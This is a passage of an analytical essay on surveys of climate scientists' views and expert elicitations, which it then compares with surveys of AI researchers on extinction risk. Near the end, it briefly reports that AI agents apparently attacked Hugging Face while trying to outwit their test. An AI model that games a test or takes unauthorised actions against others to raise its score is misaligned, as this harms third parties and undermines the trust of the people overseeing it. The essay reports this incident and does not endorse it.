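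Bast and Taylor also overstated the same results when they wrote that "nearly half of climate scientists" disagreed with the supposed consensus. Only 30% had disagreed. They reached nearly half by adding the 14% who chose the midpoint of the scale, whom they had labelled uncertain.

### The dispute over the 2003 sample

After the password for the 2003 survey leaked, critics said that climate sceptics could have filled in the questionnaire, perhaps several times each. Bray and von Storch replied that nobody had accused "climate change alarmists" of doing the same. This did not address the critics' concern, because the password had reportedly been sent to a list of sceptics.

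Bray and von Storch also compared the 1996 and 2003 answers using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of answers are distributed differently. They found no clear difference on 34 of the 67 shared questions, and took this, along with the respondents' backgrounds, as a sign that the samples had much in common. But the answers to the other 33 must have differed, when chance alone would produce about three differences at the usual threshold. The test also can't distinguish a biased sample from a real change of opinion. If sceptics had answered the survey in large numbers while genuine climate scientists became more convinced, the two effects could have cancelled out.

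A better defence is that any sceptics who used the leaked password would have lowered agreement in 2003, yet agreement rose. About 54 people strongly disagreed that climate change was mostly human-caused. If they were all intruders, excluding them would raise agreement from 56% to 62%. The leak is therefore a good reason to distrust the exact 2003 percentages, but it gives little reason to doubt that opinion had moved towards a human cause.

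The change in respondents' nationalities is a bigger problem for the comparison. Americans made up 27% of respondents in 1996 and 67% in 2003, while Germans fell from 42% to 10%, perhaps because the second questionnaire was only in English. If Americans were more inclined to blame human activity, the average answer could have shifted without anyone changing their mind.

The mix of countries could explain the whole rise on the attribution question only if about 70% of Americans and 30% of everyone else had agreed in both years. For the existence question, the figures would have to be about 99% and 49%. Differences that large are unlikely, so the mix probably explains only part of the shift. The share of respondents with five years' experience or less also fell, from 30% to 14% in the 2003 sample.

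### New wording in 2008 and 2013

In *CliSci2008*, Bray and von Storch (2010) describe a more controlled third round. They invited authors from leading climate journals, authors whose papers had featured in an earlier study of scientific consensus, and staff of climate institutes. Each invitation allowed only one reply, which prevented repeat voting. They received about 375 replies, a response rate of 18%.

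The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2008), in *A new survey of scientists*, warned readers of the blog RealClimate about the survey series, complaining that the questions were vague and that it was unclear who was qualified to respond. Bray and von Storch (2008), in *A Response to RealClimate Concerning A New Survey of Climate Scientists*, called his criticism "preemptive" because he had published it two days before the survey closed.

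*A survey of the perceptions of climate scientists 2013* (Bray and von Storch, 2014) used the 2008 list with more names added. It received 286 replies from 4,491 working addresses, or about 6%. Nearly half of the respondents had contributed to an IPCC report, for example as authors or reviewers.

In both rounds, respondents rated how convinced they were of a claim from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much), so a high number now meant agreement.

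| Claim | Mean, 2008 | Mean, 2013 | Answered 5 to 7, 2013 | Answered 6 or 7, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change, natural or human-caused, is occurring now | 6.44 | 6.56 | 95% | 91% |
| Most recent or near-future climate change is, or will be, human-caused | 5.68 | 5.74 | 81% | 71% |
| Climate change is a very serious and dangerous threat to humanity | 5.57 | 5.61 | 81% | 65% |

On the old scale, the 2008 mean for human cause would be 2.32, compared with 3.62 in 2003. That drop is more than twice the change between 1996 and 2003, but some of it must be due to the wording. The new question asked only about recent and near-future change, and the 2008 questionnaire defined climate change as change between 1850 and 2100. A scientist who had disagreed in 2003 because of the ice ages could now agree without changing their mind. The question about whether the planet was warming also became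 easier to agree with, because it no longer required respondents to "say for certain" that it was.

Between 2008 and 2013, when the wording stayed the same, the means rose by only 0.04 to 0.12, which could easily be chance. The wording was also consistent from 1996 to 2003, but answers shifted substantially over that period. These surveys alone can't show how much opinion moved between 2003 and 2008, although Lichter's results suggest that the longer-term change was real.

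In 2013, Bray and von Storch added a question asking what percentage of the warming since 1850 was due to human activity. The mean answer was 71%, and 82% of respondents gave a figure above half. Of the 36 who gave a figure below half, only four said zero. If the 1996 and 2003 respondents were at all similar, many of those who disagreed with "mostly" would still have accepted some human influence.

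In 2008, respondents also rated the potential for catastrophe if nobody did anything about climate change, from 1 (very low) to 7 (very high). For their own country, the mean was 3.2 over ten years and 4.6 over fifty. For other parts of the world, the means were 4.3 and 5.7.

Fewer respondents agreed with all three claims in the table than with any one of them. A reader commenting on Bray's *Misrepresentation of Bray and von Storch survey* (2014) calculated that 55% of respondents to the 2013 survey had chosen 6 or 7 for all three.

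Bray wrote that post to protest a *Wall Street Journal* article by Joseph Bast and the climate scientist Roy Spencer. Bast and Spencer had cited the surveys as evidence that most climate scientists didn't think processes such as cloud formation were understood well enough to predict future climate change. Bray replied that respondents rated the models' handling of clouds separately from their simulation of future temperatures, and rated the temperature simulations considerably better. The correlation between the two ratings was only 0.09.

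Bray is right that a low rating for clouds doesn't show what scientists think of temperature forecasts. But respondents to the 2008 survey, the one Bast and Spencer cited, had only moderate confidence in those forecasts. On a scale from 1 (very poor) to 7 (very good), they rated the global models 4.2 for temperatures over the next ten years and 3.7 for the next fifty.

### Specialists and other earth scientists

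In late 2008, Peter Doran of the University of Illinois at Chicago and his former student Maggie Kendall Zimmerman surveyed a much wider group for the study that Skeptical Science cites. They emailed more than 10,200 earth scientists listed in a directory of geoscience departments and received 3,146 replies, according to *Survey: Scientists agree human-induced global warming is real* (2009), a university news release. Only invited scientists could respond, and the survey software blocked repeat votes.

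About 90% of respondents said that global temperatures had risen from pre-1800 levels, and 82% said that human activity was a significant factor. Agreement about human activity ranged from 47% among petroleum geologists and 64% among meteorologists to 97% among climatologists active in research.

The 97% figure comes from a very small group of specialists. *Examining the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (Doran and Kendall Zimmerman, 2009) defined them as people who named climate science as their field and had published more than half of their recent peer-reviewed papers on climate change. Only 79 respondents, or 2.5%, met both conditions. Of these, 76 said temperatures had risen, and 75 of the 77 whose answers counted for the second question said human activity was a significant factor. With so few people, the true share among such specialists could plausibly be as low as 91%. If the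 two specialists whose answers were not counted had both said no, the figure would have been 95%.

Doran and Kendall Zimmerman also asked whether human activity was a "significant" factor, which is easier to agree with than saying it is the main cause. That helps explain why they found near-unanimity among specialists, while 11% of Bray and von Storch's 2013 respondents leaned against the claim that recent or near-future climate change was mostly human-caused.

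Doran concluded that people who know more about climate science are more likely to believe in global warming and humanity's contribution to it. Knowledge probably explains at least some of the difference between specialists and other scientists, since the specialists worked on the subject of the question. Most meteorologists, Doran pointed out, study short-term weather. But scientists who already believed that people were changing the climate also had more reason to specialise in it, and petroleum geologists may have had a financial reason to doubt that people were changing it. A single survey can't separate these effects.

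The gradient seems to have been weaker among climate scientists themselves. In a paper summarised in *CliSci2008*, Bray found that people who had taken part in the IPCC's work and those who hadn't differed little on most questions about the consensus. The larger divide was between climate science and neighbouring fields.

Bray and von Storch announced their 2003 survey openly, but drew their 2008 sample largely from published climate authors. If active climate researchers were more convinced than the other people who saw the 2003 announcement, the new sample would have raised the averages even if nobody had changed their mind.

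### New evidence between the rounds

Some of the evidence for doubt changed during these years. Bast and Taylor, who had no wish to strengthen the case for a consensus, acknowledge that satellite data that had once shown little or no warming showed an upward trend when re-analyzed. The trend was smaller than the one recorded by ground thermometers. In 2007 the IPCC concluded that most of the warming since the mid-twentieth century was very likely due to greenhouse gases from human activity. About two-thirds of the 2013 respondents said they had become more confident in that conclusion since then.

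Between 1996 and 2003, climate scientists became much surer that the planet was warming. The mean answer moved by 0.98 points on that question and by 0.55 on the attribution question. It moved by only 0.16 on whether models could accurately predict the future climate, and that change could be due to chance. The larger change on warming is what we would expect if better measurements caused the shift.

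They did think that other knowledge had improved. Their mean agreement that science could reasonably assess the effects of greenhouse gases rose from 4.47 to 4.84, on a scale where 7 meant strong agreement. Bray and von Storch call this rise statistically insignificant in their text, but their appendix shows that a rise this large would almost never occur by chance. The text appears to give the standard error in place of the significance level. In 2003, 60% of respondents also said that uncertainty about climate change had fallen over the previous ten years.

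The surveys can't prove that the new evidence changed anyone's mind. Publicity increased over the same years, the IPCC issued successive reports, and some scientists may have followed their colleagues. Bray and von Storch didn't set out to question the same people each time, so it is also unclear how much of the shift came from individuals changing their views and how much from more convinced scientists replacing less convinced ones.

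In Lichter's 2007 survey, only 3% of respondents said officials or government agencies had pressed them to exaggerate the evidence for human-caused warming, and 5% reported pressure to play it down. Open political pressure therefore seems too rare to explain the shift, but scientists who had quietly adopted the majority's opinion would not have reported any. To separate the influence of evidence from that of colleagues, researchers would have had to question the same scientists before and after a major finding, such as the satellite correction, and ask what had changed their minds.

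## What climate experts said about magnitude and catastrophe

By 2013 about four in five climate scientists were convinced that recent or near-future climate change was mostly human-caused. That agreement did not settle how far temperatures would rise or whether the climate might change abruptly or irreversibly. Researchers have mostly put these questions to small panels of specialists, but a campaign group asked the most extreme one.

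### The Greenpeace survey

In December 1991 and January 1992, Greenpeace International surveyed 400 scientists, including everyone involved in the IPCC's report and others who had published relevant papers in *Science* or *Nature* in 1991. Of these, 113 replied. According to Stewart and colleagues, the key question was whether there would be a "point-of-no-return" at which business-as-usual policies would "run a serious risk of instigating a runaway greenhouse effect". Fifteen scientists (13%) answered "probably", 36 (32%) "possibly" and 53 (47%) "probably not". The other nine gave a different answer or none.

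A runaway greenhouse effect, in the strict sense, would end life on Earth. Warm air holds more water vapour, which traps heat and warms the air further. Normally a warmer planet also sends more heat into space, which limits the warming. But if the atmosphere becomes hot and wet enough, the heat escaping to space reaches a maximum. A planet that absorbs more sunlight than this maximum keeps heating up until its oceans have evaporated, as probably happened on Venus.

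In *The Runaway Greenhouse* (2012), Colin Goldblatt and Andrew Watson reviewed the physics and concluded that adding carbon dioxide to the air was unlikely, even in principle, to trigger a full runaway on Earth, though too little is known about hot, steamy atmospheres to rule it out. In 2013 Goldblatt and three other colleagues calculated that a runaway would be easier to start than scientists had thought, but that human emissions were probably still insufficient.

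The 53 scientists who answered "probably not" therefore seem to have been right about the strict meaning. But people also use the term loosely for any warming that feeds on itself, for example when thawing ground releases methane. Greenpeace didn't specify which meaning it intended, so some of the 51 who answered "probably" or "possibly" may have meant something much milder than boiling oceans.

Greenpeace combined the "probably" and "possibly" answers and announced that almost half of the scientists believed a runaway greenhouse effect was possible without cuts in emissions. Its scientific director for climate, Jeremy Leggett, said the result revealed a fear of "complete ecological collapse" among a growing number of climate scientists. Stewart and colleagues objected that the question didn't mention fear or ecological collapse, and that a single survey can't show whether a belief is spreading.

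Opponents of climate regulation counted only the "probably" answers. Oliveria's *Chicken Littles Running Scared*, a 1997 newspaper editorial against an international climate treaty, said that just 13% of the scientists believed runaway warming would occur, and called the people who worried about warming a fringe minority. But those 15 scientists had said only that the climate would probably reach a point where runaway warming was a serious risk. For example, a scientist could give an 80% chance of reaching a point where the risk of runaway warming was 10%, which implies about an 8% chance that it would occur.

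Neither side's figure is a good measure of opinion, because the answer options overlap. A scientist who put the chance at 10% could truthfully choose "possibly" or "probably not", and nearly four in five respondents chose one of those two. Greenpeace would have learned much more by asking for a numerical probability.

### How an expert elicitation works

Researchers who run an expert elicitation do ask for numbers. Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University, who has run several on climate change, describes the method in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* as a way to get "carefully reasoned judgments from experts about an uncertain quantity or process" in their own field. The experts often answer with a probability distribution, which shows how likely they think each possible value is.

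Climate sensitivity is the eventual rise in average surface temperature if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubles. To survey experts about an uncertain quantity like this, researchers first define it precisely so that every expert answers the same question. They then choose a small number of specialists, usually for their knowledge and range of views.

In the interview, the expert goes through the evidence and explains what makes her unsure. The interviewer then asks for a high temperature that she thinks the actual figure has only a 5% chance of exceeding, and a low one that she thinks it has only a 5% chance of falling below. Interviewers usually ask for the middle estimate last, because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it and give too narrow a range.

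The interviewer can check the numbers with imaginary bets. If the expert gives warming above 6°C a 5% chance, she should be as willing to bet on it as on drawing the only red ball from an urn of twenty balls, for the same prize. If she prefers the urn, 5% is probably too high. She then reviews all her answers and revises any that are inconsistent with each other.

Finally, the researchers decide whether to combine the experts' answers. Roughgarden and Schneider (1999) point out in *Climate Change Policy* that some specialists in the method oppose combining answers when the experts start from fundamentally different assumptions. An average can then hide the disagreement, as the National Defense University's 1978 forecast did.

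### How much the planet would warm

Morgan and David Keith used the method for *Subjective Judgments by Climate Experts* (1995), in which 16 American climate scientists gave probability distributions for climate sensitivity. *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty about climate change?* (Millner, Calel and colleagues, 2013) compared these with the answers of two later panels. The later scientists' low, middle and high estimates were all substantially higher. The two later panels gave similar answers, so the increase is less likely to be due to one unusual choice of experts.

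In one of the later panels, Zickfeld, Morgan and colleagues interviewed 14 leading climate scientists face to face (*Expert judgments about transient climate response to alternative future trajectories*, 2010). The scientists considered three scenarios for radiative forcing, the extra heating effect of greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate. Even for a moderate increase in forcing by 2050, their median estimates of warming since 2000 ranged from 0.8°C to 1.8°C.

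Some of the scientists' interquartile ranges (the middle half of each probability distribution) didn't overlap. If one scientist's range ends at 1.1°C and another's begins at 1.3°C, the first gives at least a 75% chance that warming will be below 1.2°C, and the second gives at least a 75% chance that it will be above. Each is therefore fairly confident that the other's best guess is wrong.

The IPCC had said that climate sensitivity was "likely" to be no higher than 4.5°C, which Zickfeld and colleagues took to mean that there was about a 17% chance it was higher. Ten of the 14 scientists on the panel gave a larger chance. All 14 named the effect of clouds on the planet's heat as the largest source of their uncertainty, and most expected twenty more years of research to reduce that uncertainty only modestly.

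Opinion may still have narrowed since 1991. In Stewart and colleagues' survey, best guesses ranged from no warming to 0.8°C per decade, while the medians from 2010 convert to between 0.16°C and 0.36°C per decade. But Stewart's 97 volunteers were more likely to include people with extreme opinions than the 2010 panel of 14 leading scientists, and the earlier question assumed that emissions would keep rising unchecked. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference is due to a change in opinion.

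### The chance of losing a quarter of world output

For *Expert opinion on climate change* (1994), the economist William Nordhaus interviewed 19 natural and social scientists about how much global warming would harm the world economy. He gave them three scenarios: warming of 3°C by 2090, 6°C by 2175, and 6°C by 2090. For each, they gave a best guess of the damage, a low estimate with a one-in-ten chance of being too high, and a high estimate with a one-in-ten chance of being too low.

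Nordhaus also asked about a catastrophe, which he defined as a lasting loss of at least a quarter of world output. Roughgarden and Schneider reprint the damage estimates of the 18 people who completed that part of the survey. These estimates limit the chance each person could consistently have given to a catastrophe. For example, someone whose high estimate was a 30% loss must have seen at least a 10% chance of losing a quarter or more. The last column of the table shows these limits for each group.

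| Group | People | Average best guess of loss, 3°C by 2090 | Average best guess of loss, 6°C by 2090 | Average chance of losing a quarter of output, 6°C by 2090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural scientists | 2 | 13.0% | 38.5% | 30–70% |
| Environmental economists | 3 | 6.6% | 13.3% | 17–37% |
| Other social scientists, mostly mainstream economists | 13 | 1.4% | 5.5% | 1–13% |
| Everyone | 18 | 3.6% | 10.4% | 7–23% |

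(Roughgarden and Schneider don't say who belonged to which group, but their group averages fit this division closely. The exception is the 3.9% they print for the social scientists in the hotter scenario, where the individual answers average 5.5%.)

For 6°C of warming by 2090, 14 of the 18 experts must have put the chance of losing a quarter of world output at 10% or less. Two must have put it between 10% and 50%, and the other two between 50% and 90%. The median was therefore no higher than 10%, although the mean could have been more than twice that. For 3°C of warming, 16 experts must have put the chance at 10% or less, and the mean was between 1% and 14%.

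Nordhaus stressed the large gap between mainstream economists and natural scientists, but this survey is weak evidence of a difference between the professions because only two natural scientists gave damage estimates. For 3°C of warming, one expected a loss of 21% of world output and the other 5%. One of the three environmental economists expected a loss of 16.3%, while the other two gave estimates of 1.9% and 1.5%, close to those of the mainstream economists.

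The experts disagreed partly about what to count as damage. Those who expected heavy damage tended to place a larger share of it outside the national accounts, which leave out harms such as the loss of species. Two experts could therefore have expected similar physical changes and still given very different estimates of economic loss.

Most of the experts, including the optimists, thought they were more likely to have greatly underestimated the damage than greatly overestimated it. In 27 of the 36 sets of estimates for the 3°C and faster 6°C scenarios, the high estimate was further from the best guess than the low estimate was.

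How researchers treat the most worried experts can change the policy advice. When Nordhaus used the survey in his model of the climate and the economy, he left out the three highest and three lowest estimates, which excluded all the natural scientists. Roughgarden and Schneider included all the experts and ran the model a thousand times, drawing the damage at random from the experts' distributions. The original model, which used Nordhaus's own damage estimate, had recommended a carbon tax of about $5 a ton for 1995. In the new runs, the median recommended tax was $23 and the mean was $40. About two-thirds of the gap between $5 and $40 arose because a few disastrous runs raised the tax far more than the mild runs lowered it.

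Economists later became more pessimistic. In a 2015 survey, economists who had published on climate change expected the warming it described to reduce global output by roughly 10% on average, far more than in older surveys, according to Sustainable Brands' *Economists Say Climate Impacts Will Be Worse Than Previously Believed*. Their average was closer to that of Nordhaus's two natural scientists than to his mainstream economists' average.

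### Tipping points

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a little extra warming causes a disproportionate change in part of the climate system. In *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009) asked specialists about five: the melting of the Greenland ice sheet, the break-up of the West Antarctic ice sheet, the loss of at least half the Amazon rainforest, a near-collapse of the Atlantic current that carries warm water north, and a shift to more persistent El Niño conditions in the Pacific.

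Some of these changes would take centuries to finish, so the team asked for the probability that warming through 2200 would start them or make them inevitable. Between October 2005 and April 2006, 52 experts filled in a computer questionnaire, each choosing the tipping points they felt able to judge.

Because so little was known, the experts could give a range of probabilities instead of a single number. The questionnaire asked whether they thought the event was more likely to happen than not, and which verbal descriptions of its likelihood they disagreed with. They then gave the lowest and highest probabilities they found acceptable. The software checked these answers for contradictions, and the experts could revise them after seeing the compiled results.

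Individual experts were very unsure. A third of the probability ranges they gave covered at least half of the scale from 0 to 1, as a range of 20% to 80% would. The ranges also differed greatly between experts. On El Niño, for example, the experts tended to split into two groups as the assumed warming increased, because some trusted a set of models that showed a shift and others pointed out that the full set of models showed no consistent trend.

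In earlier interviews about the Atlantic current, which Kriegler and colleagues cite, 12 scientists disagreed even more sharply. For warming of 4–8°C, those who thought a shutdown possible gave probabilities from 5% to 95% that it would happen by 2100.

Despite the experts' disagreement, Kriegler and colleagues calculated a minimum probability of triggering at least one of the five tipping points. Using the lowest probabilities the experts would accept, and giving the least worried experts the most weight, they got 16% if the planet warmed by 2–4°C above its temperature in 2000, and 56% if it warmed by more than 4°C. Weighting the experts equally raised these minimums to 36% and 69%. The researchers argue that wide disagreement doesn't mean that experts consider an event unlikely.

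These minimums are lower limits on the panel's opinion, but not necessarily on the field's. Experts who worried about tipping points had more reason to take part, as Kriegler and colleagues acknowledge. Nine of the 52 gave no probabilities, and others skipped particular events because the models were inconclusive or the danger seemed too distant. One gave no estimate for Greenland because even the fastest melting would take 600 years, which the expert considered too slow to be dangerous. If those who didn't answer were less worried than the rest, their answers would have lowered the result.

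### Disagreement after the cause was settled

Nordhaus held his interviews while scientists were still divided over the human role in warming, so his survey can't show what happened once they agreed. The panels on tipping points and future temperatures are more useful because they answered between 2005 and 2010, when most climate scientists accepted that humans were causing warming. The panelists still disagreed widely about how much warming to expect and how likely it was to cause abrupt change.

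The questions depend on different knowledge. Scientists can work out what caused past warming by comparing it with the patterns that the sun, volcanoes and greenhouse gases would each produce. To forecast future warming, they also need to know how clouds will respond to temperatures nobody has measured. To forecast the fate of West Antarctica's ice, they need to know how an ice sheet breaks up, and the IPCC reported in 2007 that it could not use its models to estimate how likely that was.

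Agreement on the cause limited the remaining disagreement. Every member of Zickfeld and colleagues' panel gave a median forecast of warming, although the highest median was more than twice the lowest. Opinions on tipping points ranged much more widely, partly because each expert was also unsure.

### Can a probability describe what experts know?

Millner and colleagues argue that elicitations can hide a deeper kind of uncertainty. In one example, an urn holds five red and five blue balls, and a second urn holds ten balls, some red and some blue, in unknown proportions. Many people are equally happy to bet on red or blue from either urn, which suggests that they give red a 50% chance in both. Yet they would rather bet on red from the urn whose contents they know. No single probability can explain both choices, because people are also responding to how little they know about the second urn.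 Economists call this lack of knowledge ambiguity.

The team tested whether climate scientists treat climate sensitivity like the second urn. Each of 29 scientists gave low, middle and high estimates in the usual way, then chose between $50 bets. A scientist whose middle estimate was 3°C was saying that warming above 3°C was as likely as drawing red from an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls. If she preferred betting on one of these to betting on the other, a single probability couldn't describe what she believed.

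Five of the 29 scientists made inconsistent choices of this kind about the climate. Three were among the nine who had avoided the unknown urn in the original puzzle, but only two were among the other 20. Millner and colleagues conclude that ambiguity, not carelessness, caused the inconsistent choices. The link was strongest for the scientists' high estimates, where theory suggests there is the least evidence.

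The result depends on very few people. If one of those three scientists had chosen consistently, the comparison would have been two out of nine against two out of 20, which could easily be chance. 24 of the 29 scientists showed no sign that a single set of probabilities misrepresented their views. But climate sensitivity is one of the most studied quantities in climate science, and Millner and colleagues expect ambiguity to be more common where less is known. They deny that ambiguity is an excuse for inaction, and think accounting for it would probably strengthen the case for cutting emissions.

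They also criticise Kriegler and colleagues for asking experts for probability ranges without first testing whether the experts needed them. An expert who could have given a single number may give a range because they were asked for one, which would make the panel look less certain than it was.

Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, accepts that on some topics nobody knows enough to make an informed prediction. Where experts do know enough, he thinks verbal descriptions of uncertainty aren't sufficient by themselves. He recommends elicitation only when the best available research won't provide enough knowledge in time for a decision, and not as a cheap substitute for research.

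By that standard, there was little reason to survey opinion about a runaway greenhouse effect, since physicists could make progress by calculating how much heat a steamy atmosphere lets out. There was more reason to ask about West Antarctica, because governments were already making decisions about emissions and the ice-sheet models couldn't yet give them a probability.

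## How the answers compare when like questions are matched

Climate scientists and AI researchers have rarely answered the same kind of question, and the table below pairs the closest matches. Until recently, surveys had almost never asked AI researchers whether something already exists. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 people who had written papers on AI whether certain kinds of AI system already exist, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian press report. With so few respondents, a figure near 25% could be off by eight percentage points even if the sample were random.

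| Type of question | Climate scientists | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Warming is certainly under way: 62% in 1996, 81% in 2003 | AI that can improve itself already exists: 26% in 2026 |
| Attribution | Climate change is mostly human-caused: 40% in 1996, 53% in 2003 | |
| Magnitude | At least an even chance of 2°C of warming within 100 years: about 70% in 1990 | Machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people: even chance by 2042 (combined forecast, 2024) |
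| General danger | Climate change will pose a very great danger within 50 to 100 years: 41% in 2007 | Self-improving AI is very plausibly a major risk to humanity within five years: 30% in 2026 |
| Catastrophe | There will "probably" or "possibly" be a point of no return with a serious risk of runaway warming: 45% in 1992 | At least a 10% chance of an extinction-level outcome: 51% in 2024 |
| Policy | Uncertainty does not remove the need for immediate policy decisions: 80% in 1996 | Society should give AI safety research more priority: 72% in 2024 |
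| State of the science | Climate change research is an "emerging science": 90% in 1991 | |

The policy questions match fairly well, but the existence questions match badly because warming was itself the change people feared, while self-improving AI is only a possible cause of harm.

### The missing AI questions

A better existence question would be "Do some of today's AI systems pursue goals that their developers did not intend?" No large survey of AI researchers seems to have included it. Grace and colleagues came closest when they asked which traits some leading AI systems might have in 2043. About 82% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, and 69% thought the same about systems often surprising people. Separately, only 20% gave better than even odds that users in 2028 would be able to learn the true reasons for an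 AI system's choices. These answers are all forecasts, whereas a climate scientist in 1996 could say whether warming had already begun.

The question would need careful wording, because two researchers could agree about everything that happened in a case and still give opposite answers. According to SMARTmania, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to outwit their test. One researcher could call that an unintended goal, while another could say that the agents had the goal their developers gave them, a high score, and chose an unauthorised way to reach it.

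An attribution question is harder to devise for AI. Climate scientists disputed how much of the warming people had caused. A comparable AI question might be whether the main cause of a known incident was a tendency the system acquired in training or the way people had set up the test. Nobody seems to have surveyed researchers about this either. There is therefore no series of AI surveys to compare with the best-known story about climate opinion, in which a divided field came to agree that people were responsible.

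### The chance that two respondents disagree

One way to compare unlike questions is to pick two respondents at random and work out how likely they are to fall on opposite sides of a threshold. Let *q* be the share of respondents at or above it. The chance that the first person is above and the second below is *q*(1 − *q*), and the reverse is equally likely, so the total is

2*q*(1 − *q*).

This is 0 if everyone is on the same side and 0.50, the highest possible value, if the group splits evenly.

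In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 47% of those who answered the main extinction question gave a probability of at least 10%, so the chance that two of them picked at random would fall on opposite sides of that line is 2 × 0.47 × 0.53, or 0.50. In the 1990 newsletter survey, about 70% of climate scientists gave 2°C of warming at least an even chance, so the same calculation gives 0.42. Of the 104 scientists who chose one of Greenpeace's three main answers, 51 said "probably" or "possibly", which gives 0.50 again. By this measure, AI authors look as divided as the Greenpeace respondents and a little more divided than the newsletter respondents.

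But the result depends heavily on the threshold. Any threshold near the median puts about half the respondents on each side and gives about 0.50, however close together their answers are. At a threshold of 10%, the measure is 0.50 whether half of a panel answers 9% and half 11%, or half answers 0% and half 100%. The 10% threshold was close to the median for AI authors, while the 50% threshold was well below the median for the climate scientists of 1990. In the fuller results that Stewart and colleagues give for the newsletter survey, the same answers produce very different values at different thresholds.

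| Survey | Threshold | Share at or above it | Chance that two respondents fall on opposite sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2024 | 10% | 51% | 0.50 |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | 25% | 26% | 0.38 |
| Newsletter, 1990 | 10% | 91% | 0.16 |
| Newsletter, 1990 | 50% | 70% | 0.42 |
| Newsletter, 1990 | 75% | 40% | 0.48 |
| Newsletter, 1990 | 90% | 19% | 0.31 |

A writer could make either group look more divided by choosing the right row.

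Averaging the measure over every threshold from 0% to 100% removes that choice. A threshold separates two people only if it lies between their answers, so the result is the average gap between two respondents' answers. Interpolating between the published figures gives a gap of about 21 percentage points for AI authors in 2024 and about 33 for climate scientists in 1990. Answers spread evenly between 0% and 100% would also give a gap of about 33 points. In percentage points, the climate scientists were more divided about 2°C of warming than the AI authors were about extinction.

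### Percentage points and odds

The order probably reverses if we use odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The middle half of AI researchers' answers in 2024 ran from 1% to 25%, a range of 24 points. As odds, the ends of that range are 1 to 99 and 1 to 3, which differ by a factor of 33.

Interpolating within the published bands puts the middle half of the 1990 climate answers between roughly 40% and 85%. That range spans about 45 points, but the odds at the top are only eight to nine times the odds at the bottom (about 17 to 3, compared with 2 to 3). Because the bands are wide, the true ratio could be as low as three or, if answers bunched at the edges of the bands, higher than the ratio for AI.

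Percentage points are the more useful scale for deciding how much to spend on preventing a disaster, because a rise from 1% to 25% adds 24% of whatever is at stake to the expected loss. Odds are more useful for judging how much evidence it would take to bring people into agreement. To move from 1% to 25%, an AI researcher would need evidence 33 times as likely to appear if disaster is coming as if it isn't. The corresponding figure for a climate scientist moving from 40% to 85% is 8.5.

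*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) plots the 1,321 answers from 2023 on a logarithmic scale, where 0.1% and 1% are as far apart as 1% and 10%. On an ordinary graph, about three-quarters of those answers would fall in the bottom quarter. The logarithmic scale makes the differences among them easier to see, but it also magnifies differences between tiny probabilities, which people find hardest to estimate. It also cannot show an answer of exactly zero.

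### Disagreement and individual uncertainty

Neither scale accounts for how unsure each respondent was. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a paper on a group of experts who forecast AI progress, reports that roughly half of the total variation in their forecasts came from individual experts' uncertainty and roughly half from disagreement between experts.

The 1991 climate survey allows a similar calculation, because Stewart and colleagues collected a best guess and a 90% range from each scientist. If each range describes a bell curve, disagreement among the scientists about the rate of warming makes up about 43% of the variation, and each scientist's own uncertainty makes up about 57%.

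For a yes-or-no event, the share due to disagreement is

*s*² / (*m*(1 − *m*)),

where *m* is the mean answer and *s* is the standard deviation. The share is 0 if everyone gives the same probability. It is 1 if everyone is certain but some are certain of yes and others of no. On the main extinction question in 2023, the mean was 16.2% and the standard deviation was 23 points, so the share is 0.053 / 0.136, or 39%. For the 2°C question in 1990, a mean of about 61% and a standard deviation of about 29 points, both estimated from the published bands, give about 35%.

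By this measure, the two groups were about equally divided. It is fairer than the threshold measure because it uses the whole range of answers, though it still compares a question about catastrophe with one about magnitude.

AI researchers may not realise how much they disagree with each other. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence will arrive. Only 10% said "a lot", and 44% said "not much".

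### Agreement on action

In both fields, people who disagreed about the size of a danger largely agreed on the need to act on it. Pillay (2024) wrote in *TIME* that AI researchers "all agree" on the need to prioritise safety research. That exaggerates, since three in ten of the 2023 respondents didn't ask for more of it, but active opposition seems rare. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reports that even in 2016, when 48% wanted society to give the subject more priority, only 12% wanted less.

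The agreement weakens when the proposal has an obvious drawback. AI authors in 2024 split almost evenly over whether progress should be faster, slower or unchanged. In the Cybernews survey, almost 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Sandle reports more than half for what appears to be the same survey, but he also counts people who would stop development.

The early climate surveys contain no comparable test because their questions about cutting emissions didn't mention a price. The respondents' interests also differed. Cutting emissions would have cost the energy industry more than it cost climate scientists, while slowing AI would directly affect AI researchers' work. But more safety research might bring some of them funding, so self-interest could partly explain both their support for it and their reluctance to slow AI.

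### The expertise gradient

The median answer to the extinction question was 9% among AI authors who had thought a lot about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, compared with 5% among those who had thought little about it. Similarly, more specialised respondents to the 2009 survey were more likely to agree that humans had a role in warming.

However, how much AI researchers had thought about the question made only a modest difference to their answers. Where they had studied made at least as much difference. The median estimate was 10% among those who took their first degree in Asia and 5% among those who took it in North America or Europe. Researchers in universities and in companies had the same median, 5%.

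The two gradients also concern different types of question. The 2009 climate question was about attribution. The 1991 survey gave weak evidence of the opposite gradient on magnitude, and Nordhaus interviewed too few natural scientists to establish a gradient on catastrophe.

### Movement over time

Within a decade, climate scientists' views shifted substantially on both whether warming was under way and whether people were the main cause. The median answers in the AI surveys have moved much less. The median for an extremely bad outcome was still 5% in 2023, and the rise from 5% to 10% on the main extinction question in 2024 reflected only a small shift in answers. The spread of answers to that question hasn't narrowed, with an interquartile range of 19 points in 2022 and 2023 and 24 in 2024.

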